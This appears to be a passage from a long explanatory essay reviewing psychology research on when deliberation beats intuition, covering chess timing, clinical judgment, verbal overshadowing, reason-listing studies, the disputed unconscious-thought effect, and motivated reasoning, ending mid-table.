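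Each additional minute that a player spent on a move was associated with a drop of 2.3 percentage points in the chance of playing the best one. The drop shrank to 1.6 points when the researchers accounted for the time left on the clock, the complexity of the position, and the gap in quality between the best and second-best moves. At that rate, a ten-minute move was about 15 points less likely to be the best than a one-minute move.

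Slow moves can be worse on average than quick ones even when thinking improves them, because players may think longer in harder positions. Suppose a grandmaster finds the best move in 80% of easy positions after one minute. In hard positions, he finds it 30% of the time after one minute and 50% after ten. If he spends one minute on easy positions and ten on hard ones, his quick moves are right 80% of the time and his slow moves only 50%, even though the extra time raised his chances in hard positions by 20 percentage points.

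Sunde and colleagues give a similar explanation. Thinking adds information, but players stop early when a good move stands out and keep thinking when none does. The drift diffusion model predicts the same pattern when the evidence is stronger for some questions than for others. Accounting for difficulty doesn't fully solve the problem, because the researchers measured how hard a position was for a computer. A player may recognize a complicated position from last month's training and find a simpler one baffling.

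The clock data support this reading. Among moves that took equally long, players were about 2 percentage points more likely to play the best move for each extra half hour they had left. Having more time helped, even though moves that took longer tended to be worse. Silicon Canals reports that the version published in 2026 covers more than 215,000 moves, including some from much faster games, and that quicker moves were better in those games too.

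Sunde and colleagues go further and suggest that long thought does not help players find the best move in complex positions, where the link between slower moves and missing the best move was especially strong. Their data don't settle this. When they measured how much worse each move was than the best one, instead of only whether it was the best, the link between slowness and worse play was weaker in complex positions. Players also chose how long to think about each move, so neither analysis can show whether thinking longer helped.

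Part of a chess player's skill is knowing when to think. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, examined more than 12 million online games. For each position, they compared the move a chess program chose after a shallow search with the move it chose after a deep one. If the second move was much better, further calculation was useful in that position. Players spent more time on such positions, and the tendency was greater among stronger players. Experts therefore seem to recognize both good moves and positions where the first move that comes to mind may not be good enough.

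### Medical diagnosis

Doctors also need to know when to doubt a first answer, but they rarely get feedback as clear as a chess player's. Kahneman and Klein consider medicine a fairly predictable environment overall, with large differences between tasks. They cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgments with those of a formula or other mechanical procedure. The procedure was more accurate in 63 studies and the professionals in 8. The other 65 found no difference.

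One reason is that people judge the same case differently on different occasions. In one study, 29 clinicians used personality test results to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. A researcher built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments, and on new cases the model was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. Each model used the same test scores as the clinician but weighed them the same way every time. Thinking longer would help with this problem only if it made clinicians more consistent.

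Deliberation has a clearer role when a case doesn't fit any familiar pattern. Kahneman and Klein note that some physicians have a talent for sensing this, which prompts them to search deliberately for the true diagnosis. They support this only with descriptions of how doctors think, which don't show how often a second look corrects a mistake.

If this account is right, just telling doctors to slow down should help little. They would spend extra time on many cases they had already recognized correctly, and they would get no help with diseases they had never learned about. Structured reflection, in which a doctor lists the findings for and against each possible diagnosis, could draw attention to a symptom that the first diagnosis leaves unexplained. It should help most when the doctor knows the disease but did not think of it first.

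The National Academies' *Helpful Shortcut or Harmful Bias?* (2026), a chapter in a guide for decision makers, recommends asking whether anything about a situation is new, because past experience may not apply to it. This is sensible advice, but the people who most need it will find it hardest to follow because, as Kahneman and Klein point out, people who lack expertise generally don't realize when they lack the knowledge they need.

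### First impressions and other people's feelings

Nearly everyone has had long practice at judging other people. Research on "thin slices", or very brief samples of behavior, has found that people can judge a stranger's professional competence quickly and accurately. The psychologist Nalini Ambady argued in 2010 that deliberation can harm such judgments. But slower judgments might be just as accurate or more so, so researchers have to compare the two directly.

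Remmers and colleagues made this comparison in the quiz-app study, *Intuitive judgments of strangers are more popular but not more accurate*, and found intuition and deliberation equally accurate. The 380 users each judged strangers intuitively in some rounds and deliberately in others, so the result can't be due to better judges preferring one method. This counts against Ambady's claim, at least for guesses about personality from short videos, but it also gives people no reason to deliberate over such guesses, since intuition takes less time.

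Reading emotions may be different. In *Trust Your Gut or Think Carefully* (2016), Ma-Kellams and Lerner asked 100 people how they would coach an employee to get better at inferring other people's feelings. Seventy-four recommended thinking intuitively, and 26 recommended thinking analytically. The researchers then tested whether the majority's advice was good.

In the main experiment, 74 executives spent three minutes writing about a time when either intuition or careful reasoning had served them well. They then held short mock job interviews in pairs. Afterward, each rated their own feelings on 20 items, such as "nervous" and "proud", and guessed their partner's ratings. Those who had written about careful reasoning guessed more accurately. Their guesses had an average correlation of 0.76 with their partners' ratings, compared with 0.66 for those who had written about intuition.

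The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and without a control group, we can't tell whether careful thought helped or intuition did harm. The writing technique is also questionable, since it produced no clear improvement in the large comparison of ways to make people think more. Ma-Kellams and Lerner found that the executives who had written about reasoning expressed more complex thoughts in their writing, but this doesn't show that they thought harder during the interviews.

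Two further studies by Ma-Kellams and Lerner compared executives with different CRT scores. In one, 449 executives tried to identify emotions from 36 photographs of people's eyes. Those with perfect CRT scores got 26.4 right on average, and those who missed every CRT question got 24.9. The link remained after the researchers accounted for intelligence, but it was small. The "right" answers were the ones most observers had agreed on, which may differ from what the people in the photographs felt.

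## Putting impressions into words: verbal overshadowing and listing reasons

The neonatal nurses could tell that an infant was ill before they could explain how they knew. People who think longer about such a judgment often try to explain it to themselves. This might help, since a stated reason can be checked, but it might also replace a good impression with a poor description of it. Psychologists have mostly tested this on memory for faces and on personal tastes.

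### Describing a bank robber

In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a 44-second film of a staged bank robbery. After 20 minutes on an unrelated task, half of the participants spent five minutes writing a description of the robber, while the others listed US states and their capitals. Everyone then tried to pick the robber out of a photo lineup. Those who had described him were 25 percentage points less likely to choose him. Psychologists use the term verbal overshadowing for this effect, in which describing something you have seen can make it harder to recognize. The result was surprising because recalling something usually makes it easier to remember later.

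Other researchers had mixed success in repeating it. *Why do words hurt*, a later review, lists both successes and failures and summarizes a 2001 meta-analysis that found a small effect. One critic also argued that the published experiments had produced significant results more often than experiments with such small samples should, which suggests that some failures went unpublished.

Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) ran a much better test in *Registered replication report: Schooler & Engstler-Schooler (1990)*, a project of the same type as the one on hurried cooperation. Thirty-one laboratories used the original film and lineup, which showed eight faces, including the robber's. Because of a mistake in the instructions, people described the robber straight after the film and then did a crossword puzzle for 20 minutes before the lineup. One laboratory noticed the error before anyone had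 analyzed the results, and 22 laboratories then ran a second round in the intended order. The mistaken order was useful because it resembled another of the 1990 experiments and allowed a direct comparison of the two orders.

| Order of tasks | Drop in correct identifications, 1990 | Average drop in the replication | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film, description, puzzle, lineup | 22 points | 4.0 points | 0.9 to 7.2 |
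| Film, puzzle, description, lineup | 25 points | 16.3 points | 12.1 to 20.5 |

(In the 1990 experiment with the first order, the gap before the lineup was 10 minutes, not 20.)

In the second round, every laboratory found a drop, ranging from 11 to 29 points. No laboratory's result in the first round was statistically significant by itself. If about half of people normally pick the robber, a researcher needs roughly 2,450 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point drop, but only about 150 for a 16-point drop, so most single experiments would miss the smaller effect. Zwaan, who had thought the experiment weak and expected it to fail, reported that his laboratory found no effect in the first round, but a reader of his blog pointed out that his estimate was 5 points, almost exactly the average.

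In *Turning the Lens* (2014), Schooler welcomes the results as proof that the effect is real, but is puzzled that it shrank. He says several of his findings were easy to obtain at first and harder later, and he suspects that something besides chance may be involved. Chance seems enough to explain why the original experiment found a drop as large as 22 points. The confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 44 points, and small experiments that overestimate an effect are more likely to be noticed and published.

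### Why the order matters

Changing the order of the tasks in the second round meant that people waited longer before describing the robber and saw the lineup immediately afterward. Alogna and colleagues can't tell which of these changes made the effect larger, and the answer matters to the police. If it was seeing the lineup right after the description, there is little to worry about, because witnesses rarely see one that soon. But witnesses usually describe a criminal some time after the crime, so if it was the longer wait before the description, many identifications could be less accurate.

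One possible cause is that describing a face distorts the memory of it. Someone who writes that the robber had "a thin face" may later look for a thin face, even if the description was wrong. A description written after 20 minutes is likely to be less accurate, which would explain why the order matters. But the original memory seems to survive. *Attenuating verbal overshadowing*, by Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino, describes another of the 1990 experiments, in which describing did less harm when people had limited time to recognize the picture. The researchers had predicted this because they assumed that people retrieve an accurate visual memory first and then a version biased by their own words. If that is right, people who have described a face may do better at a lineup by answering quickly.

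Describing a face may also change how people look at the next one. A person has to describe the hair, nose and chin separately, but recognizing a face depends heavily on how its features fit together. People may still be comparing noses and chins when the lineup appears. If this is right, even an accurate description can do harm, and the harm should fade if people do something else before the lineup, such as the crossword in the first round.

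A third possibility is that describing the robber makes people less willing to choose anyone, perhaps because the task shows them how little they remember. The participants' mistakes fit this idea. They could pick the wrong face or say that the robber wasn't there, and wrong faces made up a smaller share of the mistakes among those who had described him, by 15 points in the second round. Suppose that of 100 people in the control group, 50 picked the robber, 25 picked someone else and 25 said he was absent. With the average differences from the second round, about 34 of 100 people who had described him would pick the robber, 23 would pick someone else and 43 would say he was absent.

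A stricter standard for choosing could produce these numbers, but so could a weaker memory, since a face that no longer looks familiar is easy to reject. Signal-detection analysis can separate the two if some participants see a lineup without the robber. In the simplest case, each witness sees one photograph and says whether it shows him. The measure of how well witnesses can tell the robber from an innocent person is

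d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is how often they identify the robber when the photograph shows him, F is how often they identify an innocent person, and z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Take a control group with H at 70% and F at 20%, which gives a d′ of 1.37. Describers identify the robber only 50% of the time. If they identify an innocent person 8.6% of the time, d′ is still 1.37, so they have only become more cautious. If they do so 20% of the time, d′ falls to 0.84, and they have become worse at telling the two apart. The police would care about the difference, because the cautious witnesses would accuse fewer innocent people.

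Every lineup in the replication included the robber, so its results provide H but not F. Schooler mentions one piece of evidence that caution is not the whole explanation. In one of the 1990 experiments, people had to choose a face and could not answer "not present", yet describing the face still made them less accurate. That experiment used photographs instead of a film, so he is careful not to conclude too much from it.

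The causes can operate together, and their importance may depend on the test. *When do words hurt* takes this view and reports that changing the kind of memory test can reduce or even reverse the effect. Researchers have also found verbal overshadowing with colors, voices, music and abstract shapes. In an experiment with wine, describing the taste made moderately experienced drinkers worse at picking out the same wine from four, but it had no effect on novices or experts. Perhaps the moderately experienced drinkers could taste more than they could describe.

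### Jams and college courses

Taste judgments, unlike lineup identifications, have no correct answer, so Wilson and Schooler (1991) used expert opinion as their standard in *Thinking too much*. In their experiment, 49 college students tasted five strawberry jams. Experts had ranked these jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th, according to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's teaching video about the experiment for the journal JoVE. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others explained why they had chosen their major. All of them then rated the jams.

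The ratings of students who hadn't analyzed their reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' rankings. For those who had, the average was 0.11, which was not significantly different from zero. For comparison, a student who ranked the five jams as the experts did, but swapped the best and third-best, would have a rank correlation of 0.6 with them. Swapping the best and fourth-best instead would give 0.1.

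In the second experiment, 243 students chose among college courses, and their choices were compared with ratings from students who had taken the courses. Some participants analyzed their reasons, and others evaluated every feature of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with the ratings than the control group's did. Wilson and Schooler think that listing reasons drew attention to features that mattered little, while evaluating every feature made the courses seem more alike. Participants did worse even with this thorough method, which resembles the weighted sum that researchers use to score choices between cars.

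The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* raises several objections to the jam experiment. One is that students may have adjusted their ratings to match the reasons they had just given, in case someone checked. This seems unlikely to explain everything, because the experimenter threw the reasons away and a different person collected the ratings anonymously. A better objection is that most students tasted all five jams before writing any reasons, so they may have mixed up or forgotten the tastes. In an early version, five students wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam, and their ratings agreed more with the experts' ratings. Five people are too few to settle the matter, but if the pattern held in a larger group, memory would be part of the problem.

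Disagreeing with experts about jam is also not clearly a mistake, because someone who likes the jam they ranked 32nd can buy it and be happy with it.

### Posters and later regret

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore asked people whether they were happy with what they had chosen. They showed 43 female students five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as one of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half of the women wrote about why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their major and career plans. After rating the posters, the women learned that they could take one home, and they chose in private.

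In the control group, 20 of the 21 women chose a painting (95%), compared with 14 of the 22 who had analyzed their reasons (64%). On a scale from 1 to 9, analyzing reasons lowered the paintings' average rating from about 7.1 to 6.0 and raised the humorous posters' average rating from about 3.9 to 5.5.

Another experimenter called the women later, in most cases after about three and a half weeks, to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what price they would sell it for. Women who had analyzed their reasons were less satisfied, averaging −0.26 on a standardized scale, compared with 0.26 for the control group. At the time of choosing, they had liked their posters at least as much as the control group did, so the dissatisfaction came later.

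Wilson and colleagues explain this with a change in how people weigh features. Most people find it hard to say what makes a Monet beautiful, but they can easily say that a cat on a rope is funny. Suppose that a woman normally gives beauty a weight of 0.7 and humor a weight of 0.3, and that she rates each poster on both:

| Poster | Beauty | Humor | Score with usual weights | Score after listing reasons |
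|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Cat | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

The last column reverses the weights because listing reasons has made humor more prominent, so she takes the cat poster home. A few weeks later, she no longer thinks about her reasons when she looks at it, her usual weights return, and she wishes she had taken the Monet.

The women's written reasons fit this account. On average, they gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, although women in the control group mostly disliked these posters. For the paintings, the figures were 1.59 and 1.20. The attitude implied by a woman's reasons also closely matched her later ratings, with an average correlation of 0.93. We can't conclude from this correlation that the reasons changed her mind, since a woman who already liked a poster would also give reasons for liking it.

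If people regret a choice because listing reasons led them to the wrong poster, those who listed reasons and still chose a painting should have been as satisfied as the control group. But their average satisfaction was −0.10, compared with 0.23 for women in the control group who chose a painting. The women who listed reasons and chose a humorous poster were the least satisfied, at −0.45, but there were only six of them in the follow-up. These comparisons are too small to reject the explanation, and women who chose different posters may have differed in other ways. Still, listing reasons may have reduced satisfaction partly in some way other than changing which poster the women chose.

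People also have some insight into how they choose. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* notes that people are often more confident in their better choices, which would be surprising if they knew nothing about why they made them.

### How well the findings hold up

Direct replications of the jam and poster experiments appear to be rare. FORRT, an organization that promotes reproducible research, keeps an atlas of replication attempts that includes neither experiment, though it covers 145 studies from the journal that published the jam experiment and 24 from the journal that published the poster experiment. The atlas is incomplete, so it may have missed some attempts. But neither experiment has been retested on the scale of verbal overshadowing, which 31 laboratories tested. The jam experiment had 49 participants and the poster experiment had 43, so both could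 easily have overestimated the effect.

Experiments with other materials provide some support. In *Carryover effects of analytic thought on preference quality*, participants rated eight Olympic dives twice, 30 minutes apart. Giving reasons made their ratings agree less with the Olympic judges' scores, even when they had already rated the same dives without giving reasons. A person's two sets of ratings also agreed best with each other when neither involved reasons. In five experiments in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, Nordgren and Dijksterhuis likewise found that deliberation made preferences less consistent. Unlike the comparisons with expert ratings, this result doesn't depend on whether experts have good taste.

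### When giving reasons does little harm

The poster experiment mostly affected women who had taken few art courses. The table compares their average ratings on the 9-point scale with those of women who had taken more.

| Posters | Few courses, control | Few courses, reasons | More courses, control | More courses, reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 7.39 | 5.56 | 6.25 | 6.50 |
| Humorous | 3.63 | 6.08 | 4.17 | 4.97 |

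Later satisfaction followed a similar pattern. Among women with few courses, it was 0.21 in the control group and −0.54 in the group that analyzed reasons. Among women with more courses, it was 0.14 and −0.02. Wilson and colleagues had data on courses for only 35 women, and the difference between women with few courses and those with more was not significant on the standard tests, so these numbers alone are not convincing. But an earlier experiment on political attitudes had also found that listing reasons changed the views of people who knew little about politics but not the views of those who knew a lot.

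The likely explanation is that knowledgeable people have more consistent beliefs about their subject. If nearly everything a person believes about a painting counts in its favor, it matters little which beliefs come to mind first. A novice's thoughts are more mixed, so the few that are easy to state may mislead them. Wilson and colleagues found some sign of this. Women with more art education gave more consistent reasons about the paintings but not about the humorous posters.

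Listing reasons should also do little harm when an object's important features are easy to name. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener, which people like for roughly the reasons they would give. They also cite experiments in which people's attitudes were not disrupted when they focused on how they felt about something without trying to explain it. It is less clear whether more thorough analysis would help. In one of their experiments, analyzing reasons four separate times changed attitudes about as much as doing it once, but none of these experiments asked people to think about their reasons for very long.

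Giving reasons can even help when a problem has a correct answer that can be defended in words. In the large comparison of ways to make people think more, it helped slightly on problems like the bat and ball. Someone who tries to justify "10 cents" may notice that the prices don't add up, but there is no similar way to discover that one's reasons for liking a poster are wrong.

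## Distraction instead of thought: the unconscious-thought claim

Dijksterhuis and Nordgren (2006) argue in *A Theory of Unconscious Thought* that, at least when a choice is complicated, people do better to learn the facts and then turn their attention to something else than to keep deliberating. They define unconscious thought as thinking about a problem while attention is elsewhere. For example, someone who can't decide between Florida and Tuscany for a vacation puts the question aside, and a day later Tuscany suddenly seems the obvious choice. According to the theory, this process takes time, unlike intuition.

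Dijksterhuis and Nordgren think that deliberation works badly for complex choices because people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. A person comparing four apartments with 12 features each has to ignore most of the 48 facts. People who deliberate also give too much weight to features that are easy to put into words, as in the experiment with the posters. In their theory, unconscious thought avoids both problems. As evidence that unconscious thought has a greater capacity, they cite estimates that people consciously process 10 to 60 bits of information per second, while the whole human system processes about 11.2 million. But vision accounts for about 10 million of those bits, so we can learn little from these estimates about how many features of an apartment a person can weigh without attending to them.

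According to the theory, some tasks still require deliberation because unconscious thought can't follow strict rules. It can't multiply 13 by 14, for example, or reject an apartment at €605 because the limit is €600. The theory therefore predicts that people will make simple choices better after deliberating and complex ones better after a distraction.

### The four cars

Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues (2006) tested this prediction in *On Making the Right Choice*. Around 80 people read about four imaginary cars, each with either 4 or 12 attributes, such as good mileage or poor legroom. The best car had 75% good attributes, two others had 50%, and the worst had 25%. Participants then spent four minutes either thinking about the cars or solving anagrams, knowing they would choose a car afterward.

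Miller (2006), in *Tough Decision?*, a news report on the experiment, wrote that most people who had thought about the cars chose the best one when each car had 4 attributes. With 12 attributes, only 25% of them did, the rate expected from random picking. Rey, Goldstein and Perruchet (2009), in *Does unconscious thought improve complex decision making?*, put the corresponding figure for distracted people at 60%. Distracted people did about as well with 12 attributes as with 4.

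Each of the two groups that read 12 attributes had 20 people, so 60% and 25% represent 12 people and 5 people. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 64 percentage points, so the true effect could have been quite small or very large. The experiment had no group that chose immediately after reading, so the gap could also mean that thinking made choices worse while distraction had no effect.

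The paper also reported on 54 shoppers leaving two stores. At a department store that sold mostly simple products, people who had thought more about their purchase were more satisfied with it a few weeks later. At IKEA, which sells mainly furniture, people who had thought more were less satisfied. But the shoppers decided how much to think, and those who couldn't find a sofa they liked may have thought the longest.

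### Which car is best?

Dijksterhuis and colleagues defined the best car as the one with the most good attributes, without weighting them by each person's priorities, so a cup holder counted as much as good handling. Waroquier, Marchiori and colleagues (2009), in *Methodological pitfalls of the Unconscious Thought paradigm*, asked 65 people to rate each attribute's importance on a 9-point scale. Handling averaged 7.68 and cup holders 1.93.

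We can estimate how much this matters from the version of the cars in *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making* (Acker, 2008). The best car, the Hatsdun, had nine good attributes, and the runner-up, the Kaiwa, had seven. If we weight each good attribute by its average importance in the ratings Waroquier and colleagues collected, the Hatsdun still wins, but only by 48.3 points to 44.2. Someone who cares a lot about legroom and easy gear shifting, the two attributes on which the Kaiwa is better, could sensibly choose it.

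This problem affects both groups, so it explains the 2006 result only if people who deliberate follow their own priorities more closely than distracted people do. Waroquier and colleagues also noticed that the 2006 paper describes one group as choosing its "favorite" car and the other as choosing the "best" one. They tested both wordings with 100 people and found no clear difference.

### Choosing before the thinking starts

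The psychologist David Shanks offered a simpler explanation in a letter to *Science* (reproduced in Bownds, 2006, *Complex Choices Better Made Unconsciously?*). The people in the thinking group had to deliberate about 48 facts they could no longer see, and four minutes of trying to remember which car lacked cup holders may have thoroughly confused them. The distracted people knew they would have no time to think later, so they probably settled on a car as soon as they finished reading. Shanks predicted that nearly everyone would choose the best car if they could study the attributes during the four minutes.

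Dijksterhuis and colleagues replied that people who deliberated also chose badly when they read the facts grouped by car, or had the facts in front of them. They added that distracted people had done better than people who chose immediately, which shouldn't happen if distracted people just remember an earlier choice. In one such experiment, 59% of distracted people, 47% of deliberators and 36% of immediate choosers picked the best apartment. But each group had only about 30 people, and Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012) point out in *The unconscious thought advantage* that even the gap between 59% and 36% fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

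Later experiments support the idea that people mostly decide while reading. When Nieuwenstein and colleagues let participants think for as long as they liked, participants took 23 seconds on average, and those who took longer were no more accurate. Most people seem to want far less than four minutes for this task.

Nieuwenstein and van Rijn also compared 26 experiments with four options and 12 attributes each. Distraction had a significant advantage in seven of them, and in six of those seven, the people who deliberated did no better than chance. Deliberators did that badly in only one of the other 19. This could mean that distraction looks good only when something about the procedure confuses the people who deliberate. It could also be luck, because if a small experiment happens to get an unusually poor group of deliberators, they will score near chance and the distracted group will look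 better by comparison.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Acker had 96 Australian students rate the cars after thinking about them, after doing a word-search puzzle, or immediately. Those who had thought about them distinguished the best car from the worst most clearly, and those who had done the puzzle did so least clearly. The theory predicts the opposite, but the groups' results overlapped a lot.

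In the first experiment of *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?* (Calvillo and Penaloza, 2009), one car was at least as good as the others on every attribute, so it was the right choice whatever a person cared about. With 12 attributes, 90% of people chose it after thinking and 80% after a distraction. With 4 attributes, the figures were 65% and 80%. Both differences were in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction, though neither was significant. With only 20 people per group, the experiment was a weak test. The researchers calculated that it had at most a 20% chance of detecting an effect as large as one that Dijksterhuis had reported.

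Waroquier and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original materials, translated into French, and found no advantage for distraction either. By 2012, Nieuwenstein and van Rijn had counted 55 published experiments on various kinds of judgment. Distraction led to better judgments in 25 of them and thinking in 4. The other 26 showed no significant difference.

They then ran four experiments of their own. Each participant made choices both after thinking and after a distraction, so the comparison did not depend on two groups being equally able.

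| Experiment | People | Chose the best option after thinking | Chose the best option after distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options with 12 attributes | 48 | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| The same, after 45 minutes of other tasks | 24 | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Eight such choices in a row | 32 | 78.9% | 74.2% |
| Five options with 15 attributes | 24 | 45.8% | 20.8% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although the last came close (p = 0.08). Distracted people did worst on the hardest choice, whereas the theory predicts that unconscious thought helps most with hard choices. But 24 people are too few to show that conscious thought is better for such choices.

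### The proponents' answer and a larger test

Strick, Dijksterhuis and other proponents argued that the failed experiments had used the wrong conditions. In a 2011 meta-analysis of published and unpublished experiments, they found that distraction had a small average advantage of 0.218 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.130 to 0.307). The advantage was larger when people read facts grouped by option, read them quickly, saw pictures, aimed to form an overall impression, and did a word-search puzzle as the distraction.

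Some of these conditions fit the theory, but it is hard to see why unconscious thought should work better during a word search than during anagrams. Dijksterhuis and colleagues had used anagrams in their 2006 car experiment, which had one of the larger effects.

Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested the argument in 2015 with 399 psychology students, under all the conditions that Strick and colleagues had found favorable. Each student made one choice after thinking and one after three minutes of word-search puzzles. One choice was between four cars and the other between four apartments. Each option had 12 attributes, and each attribute appeared for 2.5 seconds. The students chose the best option 58.2% of the time after thinking and 61.9% of the time after the puzzles, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.30).

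The experiment also tested whether forced deliberation does harm. Half of the students had to think for three minutes, and the other half could stop when they wanted. The first group chose the best option 59.4% of the time, compared with 56.9% for the second. So having to think for longer doesn't by itself ruin people's choices, and it can't easily explain why thinkers did so badly in 2006.

To measure how strongly their results counted against the effect, Nieuwenstein and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

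Bayes factor = P(data if there is no effect) / P(data if there is an effect)

They based the second hypothesis on six of the proponents' experiments, in which 62% of people chose the best option after distraction and 31% after thinking. To match those experiments, they used only each student's first choice, which was the best option 55.2% of the time after the puzzles and 55.6% after thinking. The Bayes factor was 7.83 in favor of no effect. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 89% confident that there is no effect. Someone who had been 90% sure of the effect should now be about 53% sure of it.

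This calculation is evidence against an effect as large as the proponents reported. It is weaker evidence against a small effect, because an advantage of 3 points would have fit the data about as well as no effect. The confidence interval for the first choices extends roughly 10 points in either direction.

### Small experiments and missing ones

Nieuwenstein and colleagues also did a meta-analysis of 61 comparisons, including their own. Of these, 45 showed no significant difference, 12 favored distraction and 4 favored thinking. All 12 results favoring distraction came from less precise experiments, which had small samples. The more precise experiments showed either no clear difference or an advantage for thinking.

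Chance should make small experiments err in both directions about equally often, but too few of these found a large advantage for thinking. Probably either journal editors preferred the surprising result or experimenters didn't submit the others. The average across all 61 comparisons was 0.15 standard deviations in favor of distraction, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.26. When the researchers used a standard method to fill in 10 results that seemed to be missing, the average fell to 0.018, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.14.

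The corrected figure is partly guesswork, because the method assumes that the lopsided pattern comes from missing studies. The small experiments might instead have differed from the larger ones in some way that made distraction more helpful. But the large replication had no missing results to fill in, and it also found no benefit from distraction.

### Doctors and diagnoses

Some researchers have recommended unconscious thought to doctors, whose bad choices can seriously harm patients. The idea gained support in 2010, when De Vries and colleagues found that clinical psychology students diagnosed two complex cases more accurately after a word puzzle than after four minutes of thought.

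In *Can medical diagnosis benefit from "unconscious thought"?* (Woolley, Kostopoulou and Delaney, 2015), 116 family physicians diagnosed three difficult cases either immediately, after a distraction, or after thinking for as long as they wanted. The three groups were about equally accurate. Half of the physicians who could think freely took 7 seconds or less, although most of the diagnoses were wrong. On two of the cases, about one in five physicians was right.

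Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks (2015), in *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect*, combined this experiment with three earlier papers on medical judgments. The average advantage for distraction was 0.14 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from −0.16 to 0.43, so the evidence is compatible with no effect, modest harm or a moderate benefit. Distraction seemed to help novices slightly and harm experts slightly, whereas Dijksterhuis and colleagues had suggested, from a study of soccer predictions, that experts would benefit more. Unlike the research on cars and apartments, these studies showed no sign of publication bias.

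### Is thinking better than choosing at once?

If people do equally well after thinking and after solving puzzles, that doesn't show that thinking helped, because both groups may have kept the choice they made while reading. To find out whether deliberation adds anything, researchers need a group that chooses immediately, and the large replication didn't have one.

In Acker's experiment and two by Calvillo and Penaloza, people rated cars on a 10-point scale. The table shows how many points higher they rated the best car than the worst.

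| Experiment | Immediately | After thinking | After distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acker | 1.97 | 2.58 | 1.24 |
| Calvillo and Penaloza, facts shown one at a time | 2.10 | 1.75 | 1.45 |
| Calvillo and Penaloza, facts shown all at once | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Distraction came last each time, but thinking beat an immediate rating in only one of the three experiments. The groups had between 20 and 34 people, and the differences could easily be due to chance. In all three experiments, people also had to think about the cars from memory, whereas most car buyers can look up the mileage again and write down what matters to them. The experiments didn't measure how much that would help.

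The results also concern how often people choose the best option, not how happy they are with it later. In an experiment described by Dijksterhuis and Nordgren, people who chose a poster to take home after nine minutes of distraction were happier with it weeks later than those who had thought about the choice or chosen at once. Nieuwenstein and colleagues found eight studies of later satisfaction but left them out of their meta-analysis, so the claim about satisfaction has been tested less thoroughly.

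### Breaks in creative work

The advice to "sleep on it" also draws on the experience of many artists and scientists, who say that an idea came to them after they had stopped working on a problem. Psychologists call this benefit of a break incubation. Researchers had trouble producing it in early experiments but had more success in later ones. Calvillo and Penaloza note that breaks sometimes help people solve problems or remember a word on the tip of their tongue.

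A break may help people solve a problem because they forget a misleading idea, not because they keep working on the problem unconsciously. Suppose someone is looking for a word that goes with "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". They think of "chocolate", which fits two of the three, and can't get past it. After a break, "chocolate" has faded and they may think of "cheese". This explanation fits a finding by Vul and Pashler, cited by Calvillo and Penaloza, that breaks helped only people who had first been misled.

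A person choosing among four cars already knows the options, so a break can't help by bringing a missing answer to mind. Forgetting is also more likely to hurt, because the choice depends on remembering facts about the cars. In the experiment with eight choices in a row, people with better memories for words chose better after a distraction (a correlation of 0.43), but memory made no clear difference when they chose after thinking. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn suggest that the puzzles interfered with people's memory of the options, and that those with good memories forgot less.

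## Lazy or motivated: does thinking correct beliefs or defend them?

Beliefs about political facts can affect our friendships, unlike the choice of an imaginary car, because the people around us often share a view of those facts. Someone who thinks hard about gun control may be looking for the truth, or for a way to keep believing what their friends believe. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people reason toward a conclusion they want, or toward one that protects their standing in a group.

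On the lazy account, people get political facts wrong because they accept the first answer that comes to mind, as they do when they answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem. More deliberation should then make them more accurate, whatever their politics. On the motivated account, people use deliberation to defend their side, so deliberating more should make partisans disagree more.

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) explain why people might reason this way. One person's opinion about climate change has practically no effect on the climate, but someone who holds an opinion their group rejects can lose the trust of friends or even a job. It can therefore make sense to believe what the group believes, and people who reason well are better at finding support for those beliefs. Kahan and colleagues expect this kind of reasoning to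 be rare, because most facts, such as whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, never become symbols of group loyalty.

The table shows how belief in a news headline should change if the reader thinks about it for longer.

| Headline | Lazy account | Motivated account |
|---|---|---|
| False, suits the reader's party | Falls | Rises |
| False, suits the other party | Falls | Falls |
| True, suits the reader's party | Does not fall | Rises |
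| True, suits the other party | Does not fall | Falls |

The accounts disagree most clearly about welcome falsehoods and unwelcome truths.

### A skin cream and a gun ban

Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 US adults the results of an invented experiment. Some participants read about a cream for skin rashes. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, give the numbers:

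| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

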